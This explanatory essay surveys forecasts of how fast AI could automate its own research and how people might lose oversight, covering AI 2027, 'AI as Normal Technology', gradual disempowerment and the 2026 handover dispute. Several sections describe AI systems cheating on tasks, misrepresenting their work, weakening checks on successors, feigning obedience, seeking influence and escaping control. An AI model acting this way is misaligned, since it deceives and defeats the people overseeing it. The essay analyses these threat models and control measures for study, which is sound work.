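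*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the human-only times add up to well over a century. The forecast fits them into about thirteen months, so it depends almost entirely on the speed-ups. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly account for this by assuming that coding becomes about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, since someone still has to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. This makes five times a reasonable guess. The speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times are for systems unlike any that exist, so there is no comparable experience to check them against.

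Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They estimate that people working without AI would need between 2.4 and a million years to complete the last step.

### How the forecast has changed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since revised its estimates of when a takeoff would start and how long it would last. In December 2025, it released a model with a slower typical takeoff, mainly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the original forecast, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving, though additional chips and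 better coding would help to sustain progress. After adjusting the model's results, Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance in under three years.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also began to simulate the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations.

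The forecast starting date has moved later and then earlier. The December model put full automation of coding in about 2032, three to five years later than the group's previous model, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Kokotajlo then moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

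The latest revision came in November 2026, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They warn that their hurried modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that these would change the main conclusions. The forecasts deserve limited confidence because they moved by several years and then most of the way back within twelve months. Still, the November revision responded to new evidence about research at Anthropic, while the December one came mainly from correcting a model.

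Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon, considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This is compatible with his earlier argument, since progress can be continuous and still become very fast.

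### Why people might lose oversight along the way

Chan and colleagues expect automation itself to weaken oversight. People who write the code and run the experiments often notice when something looks odd. As AI takes over this work, they have fewer chances to spot problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An engineer who hasn't debugged a training run for a year may be unable to tell whether an AI system's explanation of a failed run is true. Companies could use other AI systems as supervisors, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and Chan and colleagues note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

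Flaws could also pass from one generation to the next. A system that does AI research may choose its successor's training data or write the tests the successor has to pass. If it has aims its developers didn't intend, it could use this work to pass them on or to weaken the checks on its successor. *AI 2027* imagines a model called Agent-4 that appears obedient while it prepares to shape its successor. A system could also pass on flaws without planning to. Current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and a system with those habits might write tests that reward them. When people build each new model, they have months to catch such a problem, but in an automated process several generations could inherit it before anyone looked.

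The speed of research makes all of this harder to correct. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI could make capabilities grow faster relative to safety research, a company's deliberations and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues calculate that research could be running ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation, on central estimates and without other bottlenecks. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

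Companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before governments or the public saw the effects. Economic statistics might not show this automation either. In 2023 Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when a system first became able to disempower humanity.

### What its supporters are unsure of

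Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion is possible but that the evidence is preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Shortages of computing power or data, long training runs and tasks that resist automation could slow such an explosion. They also suggest that AI might surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them generally, which would give society more time to respond. That extra time is less reassuring for oversight, because skill at hacking could help a system escape.

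AI might also speed up safety research, including work on better ways to monitor AI. Whether that would be enough depends partly on how much of their new labour companies assign to it. Twenty million automated researchers could do a great deal of safety work, but people would still have to judge whether to trust the results, and the systems doing the work might be the same ones people suspect.

Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that the AI Futures Project's model was less trustworthy on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would happen, because researchers have paid so little attention to takeoff speed. Davidson expected to look back on the 2023 probabilities as unreasonable. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible and how dangerous it would be.

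The forecasts also don't account for people choosing to go slower. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that companies advance as fast as is technically feasible, and Davidson makes a similar assumption when he estimates that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. A company could choose not to use its best systems to speed up AI research. Davidson thinks companies would be strongly tempted to use them, and would be more likely to resist if they had committed in advance to pausing under specific conditions that others can verify.

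## The view that it would take decades and stay manageable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Forecasts of a takeoff lasting months depend on how fast AI could improve inside a company, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that speed matters much less than the forecasters suppose.

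In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the claims of a slow timetable and continued human control rest on largely different arguments, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. The economic claim is that better AI won't by itself remove the obstacles to using it. The safety claim is that people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first solving alignment (getting a system to act as its developers and users intend).

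### From a new model to a changed workplace

On this view, a new technology passes through four stages. Researchers invent a method, firms build products from it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. Slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* give language models as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps with AI as early adoption.

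Each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, as better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone, whereas AlphaZero could lose games without harming anyone.

Adoption takes time even when a product is free. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These figures show that people can have access to AI and use it little, but they are old for such a fast-moving field, and the gap between access and use may have changed.

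The last stage was the slowest for electricity. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, its benefits barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, a change that also required new ways to hire, train and manage workers.

Organisations have further reasons to wait when mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had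 been relying on doctors to spot the disease first.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors before modern technology, but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI system could likewise be extremely capable but have little power if nobody gave it the means to act.

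Both sides can therefore accept that AI will keep getting more capable and that a system with enough power could escape control. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep a vastly capable system from gaining power, so they try to make its aims harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the system's power, whatever its aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI under human control largely with methods that engineers already use. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. A circuit breaker halts a system that crosses a safety threshold. Designers can make important actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company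 would lose business to a less careful rival.

They also expect organisations to try AI on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

This is less reassuring if a system behaves well only until it becomes powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it lying. But the way they describe trust building gradually depends on a system behaving in small jobs as it would in large ones, and models have become better at telling a test from real use.

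Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI working alone could far surpass people who use AI. Chess is an exception, because a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice, but they think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction covers only persuasion against self-interest, so AI could beat professionals at changing political opinions without refuting it. An AI that wanted help to escape also would not need to be the world's best persuader if it could find one careless engineer.

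The distinction between capability and power is clearer for some skills than others. Knowing how to treat sepsis doesn't give a system control of a hospital. Hacking, however, is the skill of gaining unauthorised access, so a system that is good enough at it can turn capability into power directly. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, as Google has done with open-source software. But that helps only if organisations install the fixes promptly, and if hospitals take years to adopt a new tool, some will probably be slow to adopt a new defence too.

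### What changed in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani when the three founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change.

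| | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capabilities | Likely to continue, though several things could slow new methods | Likely to remain fast |
| AI doing AI research | Far off, and more likely to grow gradually than to arrive all at once | Not yet possible for open-ended research, but important enough to test regularly |
| Main limit on social change | The speed of people and organisations | The same |
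| Timescale for social change | Decades | The four theses that sum up the position give no number |
| Best protection | Resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover | The same, with alignment as one part of a wider set of defences |

Accepting fast progress changed Narayanan and Kapoor's position less than it might seem. They had already argued in the 2025 essay that their conclusions would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from how people deploy AI. In the guide, they said they had barely discussed self-improvement because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve a sustained loop of self-improvement. The new organisation plans to look for early signs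 of such a loop.

The 2026 text also puts more weight on reforming institutions. Kapoor and colleagues agree that even if AI speeds up drug discovery, years of clinical trials could still delay new medicines, but they ask how to make the trials faster, for example by replacing some of them with computer simulations. But they expect people to have time to adapt partly because institutions are slow, so successful reform would leave less time.

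### Research without an answer key

AI has improved fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can set a model millions of programming problems, run its code and reward whatever passes the tests. They can't as easily score whether a research question was worth asking. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task, and think most forecasts of self-improvement rely too heavily on the checkable kind.

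Kapoor's team tested this by giving an AI system the research questions behind two new machine-learning papers and asking the papers' authors to grade its work. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each project. *Nature* reported the results, and Huxiu (2026) republished the report in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*.

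The system ran hundreds of experiments, wrote passable literature reviews and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing credit unused. The authors gave its two projects scores of two and one out of six.

Newer tests have also found a gap. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 models 45 AI research tasks. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the distance between a working baseline and the best possible score. The best possible score was often perfection, which people might not reach either, so the result doesn't mean the model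 was 30% as good as a researcher.

Two projects and one technique are small samples, and some experts told *Nature* that better software around the model would have fixed some of the failures. The results are good evidence that AI could not run open-ended research alone in 2026, but they give little indication of how long that will last. A company could also speed up its research considerably by automating only the parts that can be checked.

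### Experiments, factories and permits

Even if AI learns to do all of this research, the physical world could slow its effects. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the usual forecast of rapid transformation into two claims. The first is that automating AI research would make AI far better very quickly. The second is that enough of these better AIs could then build radical new technology within a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim quite plausible. The second rests on the much less certain assumption that the world mainly lacks skilled workers.

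Some facts can be learned only from experiments. Reasoning alone can't show how a new drug affects patients after five years if no patient has taken it. Simulations can replace some experiments, but researchers need real measurements to build and check them. AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins partly because laboratories had spent decades measuring them. Experiments on people, companies or economic policy can also harm society, so Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale them up quickly.

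Adding researchers doesn't help much when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means to divide that effort, coordinate it and combine the results. Effort has usually been scarcer. If AI supplied millions of researchers, organising them could become the limit instead, although teams of AI agents might also improve how research is organised.

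A successful experiment still has to be turned into a product. A manufacturer may need a new machine, and the machine's maker may need a part that a third company can't supply until it expands its plant. AI could plan all of this in an afternoon, but construction and deliveries would still take time. Robots could speed up construction once there were enough of them, but today's factories would have to make the first ones. Regulators then need evidence that the product is safe, which in medicine usually means more experiments.

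How much all this slows progress depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose a new kind of battery takes ten years to develop, with four years of analysis and design and six of experiments and construction. If AI made the analysis and design instant, the project would take six years. If AI also chose experiments well enough to cut the physical work to two years, progress would be five times as fast as before.

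A decade of industrial progress every two years would be far from normal. Physical limits are a strong argument against going from today's technology to science-fiction technology in a few weeks, but they don't justify an estimate of decades unless people and institutions are also slow to change.

### Years of progress in one calendar year

Several writers have estimated how many years of progress, at the old pace, AI could fit into one year. Most of these estimates concern progress in AI itself, including Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-ups of 5 to 2,000 times and Davidson and Houlden's more cautious figures. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers considered how much faster three, ten and thirty years' worth of progress might happen. Most of the researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint.

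The one measured figure is much lower. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so the estimate does not test what full automation would do.

Kapoor and colleagues note that many heads of AI companies make a bolder prediction about technology in general: a century of progress in the next few years. If "a few" means five, that is twenty years of progress per year, and the ten-year battery project would have to take six months. Even if the thinking took no time, six years of physical work would have to fit into those six months. The estimates for software give no reason to think this is possible, because improving software doesn't require physical work like building a battery factory.

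How quickly a system could move beyond oversight depends partly on whether it needs new technology. A system that had to invent its own weapons or robots would be slowed by experiments and suppliers, and people might notice the orders and the building work. Using rented servers, stolen passwords and hired help instead would avoid most of these delays.

### Systems that stay inside the company

The diffusion argument is about how long society takes to adopt AI, but AI companies are the first users of their own systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. Neither change required hospitals or banks to adopt AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also did so without being widely adopted.

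Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that use inside a company is still deployment, and that the company can limit its agents' access and audit what they do. Against an agent that escapes and copies itself, their essay recommends the same defences as against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure. This is a reasonable plan for limiting the damage. But the time available would then depend on how well a handful of companies contain their systems, which we can't predict from the forty years that factories took to adapt to electricity.

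Digital work also avoids many of the delays that slowed self-driving cars. A failed AI experiment, for example, wastes computing time but rarely hurts anyone. When software does cause harm, it can do so faster than institutions respond. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which have protected traders since but came too late for those trading that day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the crash as a model of how to regulate a new danger, and it is a good model when the first failure is survivable.

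### Whether competition would wear the controls down

A company that gives its AI more freedom might work faster than a careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races like this are common and that governments know how to end them. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

Customers and licensing authorities can also punish carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

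Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where this didn't work. A car crash is obvious and usually has an identifiable cause, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of oversight could be just as hard to see, especially if the company didn't know its system was misbehaving. The essay leaves out military AI, where pressure to hand decisions to AI could be strong and much of the evidence is secret.

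### A gradual start

*AI is not normal technology*, a forum essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but a sufficiently capable AI could study how a company works, write the software needed to fit itself in, and take over the tasks that staff were slow to change. Adoption might then speed up as AI improved.

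Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and that laws and professional rules change only when many people agree. These obstacles could hold back AI in hospitals and courts for a long time. They would be weaker for a new firm that used AI for everything from its first day, because it would have no established practices to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the slow period would last forever. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and many people's jobs consist of controlling it, and they say they don't know what would follow. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

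## The view that oversight would be given up gradually

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future in which many people's jobs consist of controlling AI. Other writers doubt that those jobs would last, because every organisation that pays people to check its AI could save time and money by checking less. On this view, people would hand over one decision after another, usually for a good reason, until they could no longer take back control. There may therefore be no distinct escape whose speed could be measured.

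Christiano described an early version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explained how it might happen across the economy, government and culture. They set no timetable, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. Critch places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, so a gradual loss of control could still be quick.

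### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals developers can score quickly. A police force can easily count reported crimes but not the crimes it prevented. If it told an AI system to reduce reported crime, the system might learn to discourage victims from reporting crimes. Investors might likewise see their wealth grow on paper while AI advisers manipulated them into thinking they still influenced how companies used it.

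At first, people would notice such problems and correct the targets. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to design the corrections, and developers would have to train that AI on something measurable too. People would keep debating what kind of future they wanted, but the debate would have less and less effect. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

He also describes a scenario he calls "going out with a bang". Training might produce some systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well because good behaviour earns them more of it. Their incentives would change once society depended on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. People could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it. A gradual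 loss of oversight can therefore end suddenly, after years in which people became less able to recover.

### Companies, states and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people's work, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. People easily overlook this second kind of influence because they have always had it.

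In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so firms have to attract workers and sell them things they want. A firm that replaces its accounts department with AI saves money, and one that lets AI choose suppliers without a manager's approval can move faster than its rivals. Neither decision does much harm by itself. But if most firms make the same choices, strikes no longer threaten them and customers who live on wages matter less.

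People could become richer while this happened. If output grew tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, workers would earn twice as much in total as before, but 88% of income would go elsewhere, so most businesses would have little need to please them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford.

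Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse unjust orders. Automating a tax office or a police force might reduce corruption and improve the service, but it would also remove people who could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and tend to respond less to their citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how the state raises money. Norwegians still staff their own government and army, so Norway's example doesn't show whether institutions would also survive the automation of those jobs.

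Culture has depended on people too, since an idea that ruined every community that adopted it would run out of people to spread it. AI can now write, recommend and summarise, so ideas may increasingly spread because they suit AI. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The case shows a pattern of behaviour passing between AI systems without anyone intending it, but Sydney did little damage and is weak evidence that AI could come to direct a whole culture.

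These changes could also undermine attempts to correct them. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it. Companies that grew rich from automation could also spend some of their money lobbying for more automation.

### The handover inside AI companies

Christiano noted in 2019 that if AI progressed quickly enough, the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that the leading companies intend something close to this. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to give as much of their research as possible to AI, even though incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face might be expected to make them increase human oversight of their next models. OpenAI says it is making strong progress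 towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

People would still read the results, review reports and try to check that the agents were doing what they were supposed to, but Piper argues that there isn't enough human attention for this. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 200,000 agents, each of which does as much work in a day as a person. Each researcher would be responsible for 200 agents and have less than two and a half minutes to check each one's work for the day. The company could ask other AI systems to pick out what mattered, but then its staff would have to trust those systems. Piper imagines a head of research who hasn't finished one AI-written report on a new model when the next arrives.

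The title of Piper's essay goes further than this argument. Managers don't read every line their employees write, and a company could automate its research while keeping the power to stop it. But its staff would have to know when to use that power, and their information would come from the systems they were supposed to be checking. The handover is still partial. Scribner (2026) reports in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it* that AI led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in September 2026.

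### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies' leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand over control on purpose. Earlier that month, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) had quoted an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026), he said that people in the industry shared the attitude because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good.

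On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, attributed this to people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Supporters compare the handover to self-driving cars, since people have good reason to drive less once the cars are demonstrably safer. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives depend on, though society would need time to adapt. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions.

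An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine oversight. Among rivals, Meta's Alexandr Wang had rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that people should have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day in a post that Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software by itself. He also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back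 on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. The February remark doesn't settle the question, because someone can want AI to make medical decisions and still oppose government by AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. That is harder to reconcile with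 his denial because it is much closer to governing, though he presented it as only one possibility.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but it may be hard to maintain. Drafting a law, assessing a tax return and advising a minister are all tasks. A country that rejected government by AI could still arrive at it by handing over one task at a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence.

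### Noticing the drift and turning back

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much of GDP it produces and how complicated laws have become. More familiar statistics, such as wages, could be misleading. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Workers who judged the situation by their pay would have little reason to object until late in the process.

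People might notice that they were losing oversight but have too much to lose by turning back. Christiano expects that countries that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared advanced AI to a workforce of 100 billion employees. Once people relied on this workforce for nearly everything, they would have no other way to get the work done, and the workforce could stop them from dismissing it.

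These arguments apply best to the later stages. Early on, people still have their jobs and votes, and can easily take back the work. A handover is also extremely unpopular with the public, according to Williams, so politicians have a reason to oppose it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt it by leading voters to block data centres, or by causing a financial crisis that left AI companies short of money. People are most likely to keep giving up oversight where the benefits are immediate and the harm is hard to see, as when an official accepts AI's advice a little more often each year. If millions of people lost their income at once, they would probably resist while they still had some power.

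### Whether the systems have to be misaligned

Christiano describes two scenarios he expects if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if developers succeed. For example, an AI system that cuts a company's staff and lobbies against a tax on automation may be doing exactly what the company asked.

One objection is that aligned systems could strengthen human institutions. A voter with a trustworthy AI adviser could understand a 900-page bill, see who would benefit from it and find others who opposed it. Governments could use AI to check that their rivals were obeying a treaty on automation, which would let them slow down without falling behind.

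Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend faster democratic procedures, better forecasting and "AI delegates" that could represent people's interests while keeping up with other AI systems. But a delegate needs something to bargain with, and even a brilliant AI negotiator can't do much for a trade union whose members the company no longer needs. Owning property may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

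Aligned systems would therefore help most if people used them early, while people still had enough power to change the rules. Their good advice would also remove one of the main causes of the drift, which is that people don't understand what they are giving up. People would still have to act together, but AI could help with that too. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that aligning individual systems isn't enough to prevent a gradual loss of control, but they don't show that such a loss would still be likely if the alignment worked.

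### Dating a loss without an event

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Christiano similarly doubts there would be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. One can still ask when people last had a practical way to reverse a decision.

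In a hypothetical case, a tax office with 1,000 inspectors starts using AI in Year 0. By Year 3, AI assesses most tax returns and 200 inspectors check samples. The office stops training new inspectors in Year 5, and by Year 9 nobody there can assess a complicated return unaided. In Year 12, ministers find that the AI has been treating some taxpayers unfairly and order the office to switch it off. The staff reply that the government could not then collect much of its revenue for years.

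The ministers had legal authority over the AI the whole time, but by about Year 9 they could no longer shut it down in practice. They found this out three years later. An alarm for forbidden actions would not have gone off, because the AI never acted outside its permitted bounds. If the office had practised working without AI for one week each year, it would have discovered the problem much earlier.

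An AI company could run the same test by asking whether its staff could still explain how their latest model was made, or build the next one, without AI's help. At the pace Piper describes, the answer could change within months, and the company might have to take the most important precautions before any system had misbehaved.

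## Whether AI research done by AI speeds up or runs into limits

Forecasts of a takeoff lasting months assume that automated research would keep getting faster. That isn't certain even with millions of AI researchers, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. To weigh the effect of more researchers against that of harder improvements, many recent studies of an intelligence explosion build on a standard model that economists developed to explain economic growth.

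### The standard model

Chan and colleagues write the model as

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of AI software. It doubles when, for example, new algorithms get the same result from half the computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is research labour, meaning the number of researchers at work, whether they are people or AI systems. The two exponents are fixed numbers:

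- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If they repeat one another's work or get in one another's way, λ is below 1.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size doubles the quality of the software at regular intervals. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount to A every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

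While people do the research, a company can offset a high β only by hiring. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting a multiple of A in place of E gives

dA/dt = c A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = c A<sup>λ−β</sup>

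Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls even though AI is doing all the work.

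The step from E to A is most reliable when better software costs less to run, since halving the cost of running a system allows twice as many copies. When the improvement makes systems smarter instead, nobody knows how many ordinary researchers each system is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number also rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Here, r always means the returns to research effort, λ/β. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but they usually differ in size. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

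### From 17 months to six years

Chan and colleagues' central example uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months because better software has recently doubled training efficiency about that often. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks.

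Small changes to the exponents make a large difference to the result:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate at the end compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 40.5 months | The same |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 115% | 75 months | 0.3 times |

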